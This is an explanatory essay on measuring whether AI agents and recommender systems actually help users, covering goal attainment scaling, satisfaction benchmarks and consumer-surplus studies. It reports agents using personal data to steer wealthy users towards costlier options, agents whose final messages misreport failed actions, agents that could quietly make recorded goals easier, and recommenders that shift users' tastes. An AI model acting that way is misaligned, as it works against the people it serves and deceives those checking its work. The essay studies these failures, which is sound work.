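An agent with access to someone's email or personal profile has evidence about them beyond their instructions and their choices between the options at hand. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with this evidence. The study used 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two levels, and the users covered every combination. Thirteen models then made recommendations from three fixed lists of 200 options each: flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans, and doctoral programmes in computer science.

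The requests didn't reveal the user's wealth. Some were just for a flight, others were for the cheapest or most comfortable one, and others set a price limit. In some trials the agent knew nothing about the user, while in others it could look up the five facts or read some or all of ten emails, such as one about a tax return. Each agent recommended five options, and Priyanshu and colleagues compared the average price of those options for the 16 wealthy users and the 16 poor ones. The full study had about 325,000 trials.

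Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users. The table shows the average gap across kinds of request for four of the 13 models when they could look up all five facts.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the gap came from higher fares for wealthy users. Agents with access to personal data recommended fares that averaged $85 more for wealthy users, and $51 less for poor ones, than the fares recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", because the information that makes a personal agent useful also lets it act against its user. They do not claim that the models intend harm.

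When Alex asks only for a flight, a higher price is not necessarily harmful, since people with more money may well prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and did not measure whether anyone would have been better off. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. But the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the most alarming figure comes from one fairly old model. The figures are also averages over five recommendations, so we can't tell which ticket an agent would have bought.

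Stating a price limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that when a model has evidence that the user is rich, it interprets "cheapest" as cheap by that user's standards, an interpretation that a $200 limit rules out.

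Hiding the user's finances also removed most of the gap, while hiding any other single fact usually did not. With GPT-5.5, hiding the user's job even raised the insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that models work out wealth from whatever clues remain, but their design gives little support for this. Among the 32 users, an executive was as likely to be poor as rich, so models could not infer wealth from a job. They often could in real life, where hiding people's finances would probably protect them less than it did here.

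The agents could infer wealth from emails, although some of these emails came close to stating it. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $248 with only two emails available and $59 with all ten. The models tended to open the financial emails first, and the other emails may have weakened their effect. These results come from invented users making single requests, with no instruction to ignore their finances. Such an instruction or newer models might reduce the gap.

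### Choosing and combining the two

A person should state her firm limits, preferably in numbers. An agent can't learn from Joan's old bookings that she must land by noon on Saturday, and "under $300" is harder to reinterpret than "cheap".

Choices are better for learning about trade-offs within those limits. The agent can offer a few pairs of options that are hard to choose between, so it does not need a long history. If Joan is offered a $240 ticket with a night in Montreal and a $290 direct one, the agent learns whether she would pay $50 more to avoid the stopover. If the tickets cost $289 and $290, almost anyone would take the direct flight, so the agent would learn little about her.

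The agent should then write down its inference, such as "You would pay at least $50 to avoid a night in an airport", and let her correct it. The success of Claude's prompts suggests that turning choices into text loses little information, and a sentence is much easier to check than a list of bookings. Ellis and Huang did not test whether people correct such sentences well.

When the instruction and the record point to different options, it is a good time for the agent to ask. In the lottery experiment, the agent was right about 80% of the time when its sources agreed, but when they conflicted, following the better source was right only about 57% of the time. For a small purchase, asking may still be more trouble than a mistake. An agent that can't ask should generally follow an instruction about the current purchase over an old habit. But it has more reason to trust repeated choices than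 a general self-description such as "I don't like taking risks".

An AI agent should not infer what someone wants from what she can afford. If a rich woman has flown economy for ten years, her flight history is better evidence of which seats she prefers than her tax return is. To check for this mistake, the agent can run her request with and without her personal data and show her both results when they differ.

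People should test whether telling or showing works better for them rather than rely on a hunch. Joan could set aside a dozen of her past bookings, along with the alternatives she turned down, and check whether her written instructions or her other bookings better predict what she chose. A difference of one or two bookings would mean little, but if one source predicts eleven correctly and the other six, she should probably give the first more weight when she next delegates a booking.

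## Judging help by the goals a person stated

An agent can understand exactly what Joan wants and still not get it for her. When she has stated a goal, a natural way to judge the help is to see how far she got towards it. This takes four steps:

1. Write down the goal before the help begins.
2. Agree what would count as reaching it, falling short of it and going beyond it.
3. Measure the result afterwards.
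4. Compare the result with what would have happened without the help.

Without the first two steps, Joan might later remember having wanted roughly what she got. The fourth step is easy to forget. If an agent finds her a $280 flight that she would have found herself in ten minutes, it has saved her ten minutes, but she would have got to Halifax anyway.

### Goal Attainment Scaling

Clinics have had a formal version of the first three steps since 1968, when Kiresuk and Sherman introduced Goal Attainment Scaling to evaluate mental health services. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The patient and clinician usually set the goals together. For each goal, they describe possible outcomes on a scale from −2 to +2, in enough detail for an independent observer to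 score the result. Zero is the outcome they expect, +2 is the best they can conceive of, and −2 is the worst they think likely.

Suppose Joan's mother is recovering from a broken hip. She can walk about 100 metres and wants to reach the shop, which is 200 metres away.

| Score | How far she can walk after three months |
|---|---|
| −2 | Clearly less than 100 metres |
| −1 | About 100 metres, as now |
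| 0 | 200 metres, as far as the shop |
| +1 | 300 metres |
| +2 | 400 metres, as far as the church |

Putting her present state at −1 rather than −2, the lowest score, lets the clinician record a decline. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement* describes the same arrangement for people with Rett syndrome, whose condition can deteriorate.

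She also wants to climb the stairs alone and to garden for half an hour. She gives walking a weight of 3, stairs 2 and gardening 1. After three months she scores +1 on walking, 0 on stairs and −1 on gardening. The formula for her overall score is

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²),

where w is the weight of each goal, x is the score on it, and ρ is the assumed correlation between scores on different goals, usually 0.3. In her case:

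- Σwx = 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 2
- Σw² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14
- (Σw)² = 6² = 36
- T = 50 + 20 / √(0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 36) = 50 + 20 / √20.6 ≈ 54.4

A score of 50 would mean that she did as well as expected overall. The square root is the standard deviation of the weighted total if each score has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ. Dividing by it gives T a standard deviation of 10, however many goals a person has, so Joan's mother did a little less than half a standard deviation better than expected.

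Her score is above 50 only because of the weights, since with equal weights the +1 and the −1 would cancel and T would be 50. *Feasibility of Goal Attainment Scaling as a patient-reported outcome measure* reports that current practice favours equal weights. The value of ρ matters less here: T would be 55.3 if ρ were 0 and 53.3 if it were 1. The number of goals also affects the score. Someone who scores +1 on a single goal gets 60, while someone who scores +1 on each of three equally weighted goals gets 63.7. This makes sense if T is meant to show how unusual a result is, but it makes T a misleading measure of how far a person got on each goal.

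### How far to trust the scores

Two people who score the same patient usually agree. Gaasterland and colleagues found eight studies that measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Five reported values of 0.9 or more, and two reported values between about 0.8 and 0.95. The eighth compared therapists' scores with those of a blinded assessor and found a correlation of only 0.478. The two scores for an individual patient could easily differ by 20 points. That study had just 29 patients, but its comparison is important because therapists have an interest in seeing their patients succeed.

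Goal Attainment Scaling detects change that standard tests miss. Among 23 children with cerebral palsy, 18 changed on their occupational therapy goals, while only one changed on a standard test of movement. This is partly because Goal Attainment Scaling measures only what the therapy was aimed at, while a standard test also covers things the therapy didn't address. The method is therefore good at showing that a therapy had an effect, but it can make the benefit look broader than it is.

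Some reported effects are too large to take at face value. Gaasterland and colleagues list effect sizes of 5 and even 9, though researchers commonly call 0.8 large. One common effect size is the average improvement divided by the spread of starting scores. Patients often start at nearly the same score on this scale by design, so dividing by the tiny spread produces a very large effect size.

Another objection is that the formula treats every step on the scale as equal, but the steps may not matter equally to the person. Each step in the table above is about 100 metres, yet reaching the shop might matter a great deal to Joan's mother, while the next 100 metres might make little difference. An average of such scores can therefore rank two patients, or two clinics, in the wrong order.

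Gaasterland and colleagues conclude that there is too little good evidence to say whether the method is valid. In eighteen studies, researchers compared its scores with other measures but never stated beforehand what relationship they expected, so they could have counted almost any result as support.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

A randomised trial can supply the fourth step, the comparison. *A new psychosocial goal-setting and manualised support intervention for independence in dementia* (Yilmaz, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 302 pairs, each a person with dementia and a family carer. Every pair set three to five goals. The researchers then randomly assigned 204 pairs to a programme of telephone or video sessions built around their goals, and 98 to routine care. Because both groups had set goals, the comparison does not measure any benefit of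 goal-setting itself.

The programme group scored 11.78 points higher after 18 months and 8.67 points higher after two years. The carers who gave these scores knew which group they were in. Researchers who did not know the groups gave similar scores, but based them on conversations with the same carers. Only 54% of pairs supplied scores at 18 months and 47% at two years, although the advantage remained under all but the most extreme assumptions about the missing pairs.

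Quality of life was not clearly better in the programme group. It scored 2.36 points higher on a questionnaire that carers completed, with a plausible range from −1.59 to 6.30. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference, that goal scores may be more sensitive than the questionnaire, or that the two measure different things. The earlier GREAT trial, with 474 participants, had a similar result. *Current trends in psychotherapies and psychosocial interventions for people with dementia* reports that people made progress on the goals the therapy targeted, but that secondary outcomes did not differ between groups.

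These results are good evidence that people can get help with particular things they care about, such as using an appliance again, but much weaker evidence that the help raised their overall welfare. A clinic that reports only goal scores may have helped its patients, but it has not shown how much their lives improved.

### Whether users do what they came for

AI companies have begun to describe success in terms of users' goals. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It says that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes to show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

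These measures could easily conflict. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants to prepare for a tough conversation with her boss. ChatGPT can't observe whether she reaches her goal, because that conversation happens the next day in her boss's office. A short visit could mean that the advice was good or that she gave up. She might return because the conversation went well, or because it went badly and she needs more advice. Return visits may be evidence that she values the service, but they don't show whether she reached her goal.

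Usage can mislead even more when people have trouble with a product. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) looks back on trials of voice assistants for older adults, in which researchers had treated frequent use as success. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they kept repeating requests that the assistant had failed to carry out. The researchers also counted a carer's frequent use as success for the person with cognitive impairment, even if that person had never used the assistant.

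OpenAI's post gives no figures for how many people do what they came to do. The nearest published data are in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), software estimated users' satisfaction from what they wrote next, and by mid-2025 positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* says that users "rate" conversations in which they seek advice more highly than requests to complete a task, but those ratings came from the software, not from users. A person may also thank ChatGPT for advice that later turns out to be useless, or get what she needs and leave without writing anything.

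Anthropic (2026) also judged success from transcripts, by having Claude answer questions about its own anonymised conversations, including how successful it had been, for the January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the sample as a million conversations in the Claude app and a million transcripts from other software that uses Claude. Success was less common on more complex work, and allowing for failures roughly halved Anthropic's forecast of productivity gains. The direction of this finding is believable, but a transcript shows only whether Claude appeared to do the task, not whether the user could use its work.

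PPC Land reports that, in a later sample, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use it better, or people who kept getting poor results may have stopped using it. So a company that measures success only among returning users will probably overestimate how often users succeed.

*Mind the Goal* (2025) reports one of the few published success rates for a deployed chatbot. A goal counted as successful if none of the chatbot's turns was defective. Of the 1,915 goals that users brought to the chatbot, called AIDA, 78% were successful, but only 66% of those that took two or more turns were. This definition is useful for finding faults, but a user can get a correct answer after one bad reply, or get only good replies and still not solve their problem.

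No AI company appears to have published figures on whether users reached goals they had recorded beforehand. Such figures would not be hard to collect. A company could ask a small random sample of users to write one line about what they want and how they will know they have it, then ask them a week later what happened. To find out how much the assistant contributed, the company could ask willing users to list several errands and let the assistant do only a randomly chosen half.

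### Completing a task and satisfying the user

Developers more often test agents on tasks with a fixed definition of success. *τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer-service agents with a language model playing the customer, and uses checks such as whether a database ends up in the right state. These checks don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure success as the designers defined it.

A benchmark's designers may define success by the company's goals rather than the customer's. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), an agent can complete a task by refusing a request that the company's policy forbids. For one kind of request, the policy requires four look-ups before the refusal, although the shipping status alone settles whether to refuse. Most models refuse first and record the customer's membership tier afterwards, which lowers their completion rate even though the customer gets the same answer.

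In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured both completion and satisfaction. They gave nine models 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser, such as finding information or booking a stay. Each task came once in its original wording and four times in the words of simulated users, who differed in age, education and other traits. A language model played these users and rated the results from one to five. On average, the nine models met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with a simulated user's wording.

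Simulated users were often unsatisfied even when the agent met all the requirements. In 646 such runs, the user gave the top rating in 63% and a rating of three or lower in 26%. An agent could also meet most of the requirements and still get a low rating. One user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it two out of five.

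Users could also be satisfied with a task that had failed. In 56% of 800 failed runs where the agent was supposed to take an action, the user believed the task was done. After seeing what had changed on the website, the user still believed this in only 27%. Some users had good reason to be satisfied. In one hiring task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped without sending it, so the benchmark recorded a failure, but the user gave it five out of five.

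Other users believed false reports. Excluding runs in which users had asked the agent to stop, users thought a failed action was done 55% of the time when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and 41% of the time when it did not. Li and colleagues warn that ratings from simulated users can't replace ratings from real people. They cite a comparison of simulated users with 451 people, in which the simulated users were more polite and gave fuller requests.

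A rating of the conversation can favour the less effective agent. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating for reaching its goal than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but only 52% of Luna's results passed a check of the outcome, compared with 83% of Gemini's. Across all the models, 36% of conversations rated 8 or more failed the check.

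The remedy is to check the outcome wherever there is a record of it, and to ask the user again after she has seen it. Joan can look up her booking on the airline's website before she says the agent did well. If she asked the agent to stop before paying, stopping there should count as success.

### Easy goals and other people's goals

All these measures depend on good goals, and the simplest way to get a high score is to set easy ones. In a study of 21 infants with motor delays, which Gaasterland and colleagues include, 49 of 84 goals ended above the expected level and only 17 below it. The therapists may have expected too little. Infants also learn to move without therapy, so the scores don't show how much the therapy contributed.

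*Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* notes that the average of 50 holds only if people set their goals without bias. A clinic whose patients average 65 may just be good, but it should ask someone uninvolved to check whether its goals were too easy. An AI agent can also make a goal easier without anyone noticing. If Joan asks to be home in time for a party for under $300, and the agent records her goal as "find flights to Halifax", it will almost certainly meet the recorded goal, even if the flights arrive too late or cost too much.

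Another danger is that the helper chooses the goal. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers* reviewed studies that used Goal Attainment Scaling. In 14 of them clinicians guided the goal-setting and scored the results, and in only two was the person with dementia the main person setting the goals. Helpers also tend to prefer goals they can address. Yilmaz and colleagues accepted only goals within their programme's scope. This was reasonable for testing the programme, but the scores can't show whether it dealt with what mattered most to each family. Helpers can reduce this problem by asking what people want before describing the help on offer, and by reporting how many goals they could not address.

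Berry, Marceau and Lunn (2023), in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, tried two other remedies with 25 women in residential treatment for substance use. One was a menu of goals, which makes people's goals easier to compare but may leave out what a particular person wants. The other was to add control goals, which the treatment does not target. If a woman improves as much on those as on her treatment goals, the treatment probably did not cause the improvement.

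### Goals that change and harm outside them

People often have good reasons to change a goal. In the dementia trial, carers said that 78% of the original goals were still relevant after 18 months. Of the rest, 30 had lapsed because the person had died, 15 because the person had moved to a care home, and 12 because declining health had made them unrealistic. Families had already achieved another seven. In five cases, the family had accepted the person's present condition and shifted its attention elsewhere. These families may have been wise to do so, or they may have given up on something that better help could have achieved.

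Scoring an agent only on the original goal can penalise it for learning what someone wants. Li and colleagues required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question before acting. On action tasks with the original wording, its completion rate fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user's answers added conditions to the original task.

Scoring only the revised goal, on the other hand, can hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent persuades Joan that no flight under $300 is available and then books her one for $400. It has fully met her new goal, even if it overlooked a cheaper ticket. The helper should keep both versions of the goal, note who proposed the change and why, and score the result against each. If Joan changed her mind because the party had moved to Sunday, the new goal is the better standard. If she changed it because of something the agent told her, someone should check whether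 that was true.

Finally, a person can reach every goal she set and still be harmed. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* gives freedom from abuse and neglect as an example. American law forbids both, so a care service has to check for them regardless of its clients' goals. An AI agent needs a similar fixed list of checks, which might cover spending more than the user allowed, disclosing private information and sending messages without her approval. If the agent gets Joan to the party for $290 but signs her up for a credit card to get the discount, her goal score will be perfect, and only a separate check will detect the card.

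## Judging help by what a person chooses

Goal scores are of little use for judging a music service, because Joan never set a goal for it. An observer can instead look at what she gives up for it. If she pays $11 a month and could stop whenever she liked, the service seems to be worth at least $11 a month to her. This inference works even though she can't describe her taste, and it gives a dollar amount that an observer can compare between services or add up over many people.

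The inference has four premises. Joan must know what she is getting and what it costs, which she may not if a free trial became a subscription without her noticing. She must have a real alternative, because if her employer sends out shifts through only one app, her keeping it is weak evidence that she likes it. Her tastes must be the same when she lives with the choice as when she makes it. She must also be choosing what she thinks best, rather than giving in to a temptation she would rather avoid.

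### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. If Joan would pay up to $30 a month for the music service, her surplus is $19. Her renewals show only that the surplus isn't negative. To measure it, economists have to learn what it would take for her to give up the service, either by watching how purchases change with the price or by offering people money to go without.

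When a person chooses among several options, economists often calculate surplus from the logit model, which gives each option a score V estimated from past choices. If one dollar off the price adds an amount b to an option's score, the surplus from a set of options is

ln(Σ e^V) / b,

apart from a constant that cancels when one set is compared with another. The model assumes that passing influences, such as mood, push each score up or down at random on each occasion, and that the person then takes the option with the highest total. The logarithm is the average size of that highest total, and dividing by b turns it into dollars.

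Suppose a streaming service lets Joan rent a concert film, which scores 1, or a documentary, which scores 0, and b is 0.1. Her surplus is ln(e¹ + e⁰) / 0.1 = $13.13 an evening. The service then adds a reality show that also scores 1, and her surplus rises to ln(e¹ + e⁰ + e¹) / 0.1 = $18.62, so the show appears to be worth $5.49 an evening to her.

Now suppose Joan chooses exactly as the model predicts but values the reality show at −1 once she has watched it. She picks it on e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e¹) = 42% of evenings, and each time she gets two points, or $20, less than her choice implied. The disappointment costs her an average of $8.45 an evening. The new option has made her worse off by $8.45 − $5.49 = $2.96 an evening, although her choices are the same in both cases.

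The apparent gain would disappear even if she disliked the show less than this. It reaches zero when each evening with the show is worth about $13 less to her than she expected.

The formula can't show such a loss, because adding any option makes the sum bigger. It also overvalues near-copies, for the same reason the logit model predicted too many sales of Beethoven. If the new option were a slightly different cut of the concert film, the formula would still value it at $5.49.

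### Paying people to give up Facebook

There are no purchases to study for free services, so researchers offer people money to stop using them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked a representative sample of American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for money. Each person saw one offer, between $1 and $1,000. The researchers carried out the choice of one person in 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

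The median user needed $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The plausible ranges overlap ($32 to $72 in 2016 and $27 to $52 in 2017), so the drop may be noise. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there asked for more, as one would expect if the offers measured how much people value Facebook. People who also used Instagram or YouTube asked for less, presumably because they had alternatives.

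The team also ran a much larger survey, with about 65,000 responses and no real payments, which asked how much people would need to be paid to give up a whole category of service for a year. The medians for 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps, $1,173 for video, $322 for social media and $168 for music. The figure for search engines may be so high partly because many people need them for work. People who lose a whole category also have no close substitute, so these figures do not measure what Google is worth to someone who could switch to Bing.

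The amounts depend heavily on how researchers ask. In another survey, people picked the best and worst options from sets of possible losses. Overall, they ranked a year without search engines as less bad than earning $1,000 less that year, a small fraction of $17,530. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that this method comes closer to measuring what people would pay for something, which is typically less than the amount they would accept to give it up. The two methods produced similar rankings of the services (a correlation of 0.911), so the order is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

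### Four weeks without Facebook

The payment people ask for to give up a service measures how much they expect to lose. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) checked this expectation by having people leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts, and the median was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61% who asked for less than $102 to deactivate.

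Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported a small increase in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. So people had demanded substantial compensation to leave Facebook, even though leaving made them feel slightly better on average.

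This is not quite a contradiction. People may value following the news or keeping up with distant friends even if it doesn't make them happier. The participants also knew that they had left Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have reported feeling better. And the experiment excluded everyone who asked for $102 or more, who might have missed Facebook badly.

The participants' later behaviour is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as their first answers. Several weeks after the experiment, those who had left were using Facebook over a fifth less than the comparison group. They also asked for up to about 14% less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. However, a 14% correction to $100 still leaves $86, so on this evidence Facebook remains valuable to its users, judged by their own choices. The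 experiment can't show whether people had learned that life without Facebook was better than they thought or had lost the habit.

### Personalised rankings

Choices can also show whether a recommender system has helped. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some customers saw personalised product rankings, while the others all saw the same list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched and bought more.

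These results alone don't show that customers were better off, since a shop can also sell more by being pushy, and searching takes time. Morozov and colleagues therefore estimated a model of how people search and buy, and used it to infer the customers' surplus and the retailer's aims. The ranking algorithm gave some weight to profit, but customers still gained substantially compared with the bestseller list. Using another model of online search, Greminger (2022) similarly finds that rankings designed to raise revenue could also benefit consumers, and were only somewhat worse for them than rankings designed for their benefit.

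The findings are plausible, because a shop makes money when people find something they want. But the experiment measured only searching and buying. The gain in surplus is an estimate from the model, which treats a purchase as a sign that the customer wanted the product. If personalized rankings led people to buy more things they later regretted, the estimate would be too high. A retailer could check this by comparing returns and later satisfaction between the two groups.

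A recommendation can also cost more than its price. In Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, the example is a highly rated restaurant across town that leaves the diner wishing she had gone to a nearby café. They propose two tests that a recommender should apply before it suggests an outing:

- The outing is likely enough to be worth more to the person than the time and money the trip takes.
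- The person's expected regret, compared with her best alternative, is small.

Suppose Joan would get $40 of enjoyment from the restaurant, but the trip would cost her $25. The café would give her $25 of enjoyment for a $5 trip. The restaurant leaves her $15 ahead, so it passes the first test. But the café would have left her $20 ahead, so she ends up $5 worse off by following the recommendation than if she had gone to the café. A record of her dinner would still count as a success for the recommender.

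Uğurel and Yabe describe the regret test as comparing the outing with what the person would have found on her own, but their formula compares it with the best available option. If Joan doesn't know about the café and would otherwise have stayed at home, the restaurant has helped her by $15, yet a strict regret test would block it. A retailer could get a fairer comparison by randomly withholding recommendations from some customers.

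### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so economists have applied the Facebook method to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month in exchange for a stated sum. Each user saw one of seven amounts from $1 to $500, and nobody received any money.

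| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the average by the number of users and by 12 to get the total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the updated total at $183 billion in July 2026. The total rose since March because the number of users grew, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

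Half of the users would have given up every chatbot for a month for $11.48 or less, but the average was $124.50 because a minority wanted much more. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60, nearly half of the average. The true average could be higher, since some would refuse much more than $500. It could also be far lower, because the people who refused weren't turning down real money. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with real payments.

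*The consumer surplus from AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes an earlier estimate that put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading companies. A small survey in December 2024 found a median surplus of only $0.52 a month. Chatbots may already have been worth far more to the public in total than they earned, but not to the typical user.

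Regular users of the tools had a median value $36.90 higher than infrequent users, while a paid subscription added only $2.90. Paying users can value a service highly without having much more surplus than free users, because their answers already account for the fee. Someone who would accept $30 to give up a $20 subscription also saves the $20, so the service is worth about $50 to her before the fee.

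Caoui (2025) used records of people who saw two models' answers to the same request and picked the one they preferred. From these choices he estimates, in a preliminary draft, that surplus rose by between $37.40 and $52.90 per user per month from 2024 to 2025. This method avoids asking people to imagine a month without chatbots. But choices between free answers don't show what a dollar is worth to the user, so that has to come from other evidence. Much of the disagreement between users was about tone, length and formatting. A user may be right that she prefers the friendlier answer, but she may not find out until later whether its advice was good.

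### Whether customers stay

Surveys and experiments are expensive, so companies often measure retention, the share of customers who keep using or paying for a service. In one respect, a renewal is better evidence than a first purchase. By her second year, Joan knows what the music service is like and has had many chances to leave if she regretted her evenings with it. A company that picks whichever design keeps more customers after a year is therefore less likely to reward regretted use than one that picks whichever gets more clicks. Morozov and colleagues argue that wanting to keep customers may also give retailers a reason to rank products in customers' interest.

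But retention gives only a minimum for how much customers value a service. Someone who values an $11 service at $11.50 and someone who values it at $100 both renew. If a redesign makes the service worth only $20 to the second person, retention won't change.

People also keep paying for things they have forgotten about, as with the gym membership that renewed twelve times. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured this with payment-card records for ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old number may stop working, and the customer has to decide whether to enter the new one. Cancellations jumped at these moments. The economists estimated that inattention raised the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. At the top of that range, most of the revenue would have disappeared if customers had paid attention.

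People who return to a free service give up only a little time, so retention is weaker evidence that the service helped them. Judging by retention can also make a successful service look bad, since a good job-search site loses its users when they find jobs.

A company could get better evidence from retention by making people decide whether to stay. It could ask subscribers once a year whether they want to continue, and cancel for those who don't answer. It could also count how many people come back without a reminder after an interruption such as an expired card. When it compares two designs, it should assign customers to them at random, because otherwise loyal customers may have picked one design themselves.

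### Systems that change the tastes they measure

A recommender system can score well by meeting people's existing tastes, but also by changing those tastes so that people are easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this could happen in a simulation, where researchers can see the users' tastes directly.

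The simulation represents each user's taste and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing. An item has high value to a user if it points the same way as her taste, none if it is at right angles, and negative value if it points the opposite way. Users choose according to the logit model. After each choice, their tastes can shift towards what they expect the system to keep offering, because they will enjoy the feed more if it matches their tastes.

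One recommender optimised for users' immediate satisfaction, while another learned to maximise the value they got over the whole run. A third did the same as the second but was also rewarded for items that users would have valued under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows how users' choices scored by each standard.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Users' original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
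|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for other tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at what users currently liked would pick the long-term recommender. But its users ended up with nothing of value by their original tastes. Each choice they made revealed a real preference, but one that the system had helped to create. The recommender that took other tastes into account scored about 30% lower than the long-term system on current tastes and far higher on the other two measures.

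Real companies can't see people's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated them from the simulated choices. These estimates gave the long-term recommender a combined score of 8.91, higher than its true score of 6.33 but still well below the estimated score of the recommender that took other tastes into account.

The simulation shows that the problem is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that the long-term system would do better by changing users' tastes. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to please, and all users readily took up tastes that suited the feed. Real people's tastes may be harder to change. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

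Treating the original taste as the right one also has a problem. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A service that taught him to enjoy them would have helped him, yet it would score badly by his original taste. Ashton and Franklin also think a random feed is a poor guide to how people's tastes would naturally develop, which seems right, since hardly anyone finds music or news by picking at random.

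Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people which changes they welcome. A service might tell a user it has inferred a liking for 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. This would catch some mistakes, but they acknowledge that a system could also influence what people want to like. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people care about how a preference forms as well as the result. Joan might be happy to acquire a taste for jazz by listening to it with a friend, but object if a company kept recommending it to her because it was cheap to license.

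A music service could look for such changes by asking new users to rate the same thirty songs when they join and again a year later. It could give a randomly chosen group a feed that did not adapt to them, then compare how far and in which direction each group's ratings moved. It could then describe the typical change to users and ask whether they were glad of it.

### When an AI agent does the choosing

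The argument from choice assumes that the person made the choice. When an AI agent books Joan's flight, the record shows which ticket the agent ranked highest. The record alone can't establish whether she would have picked the same ticket.

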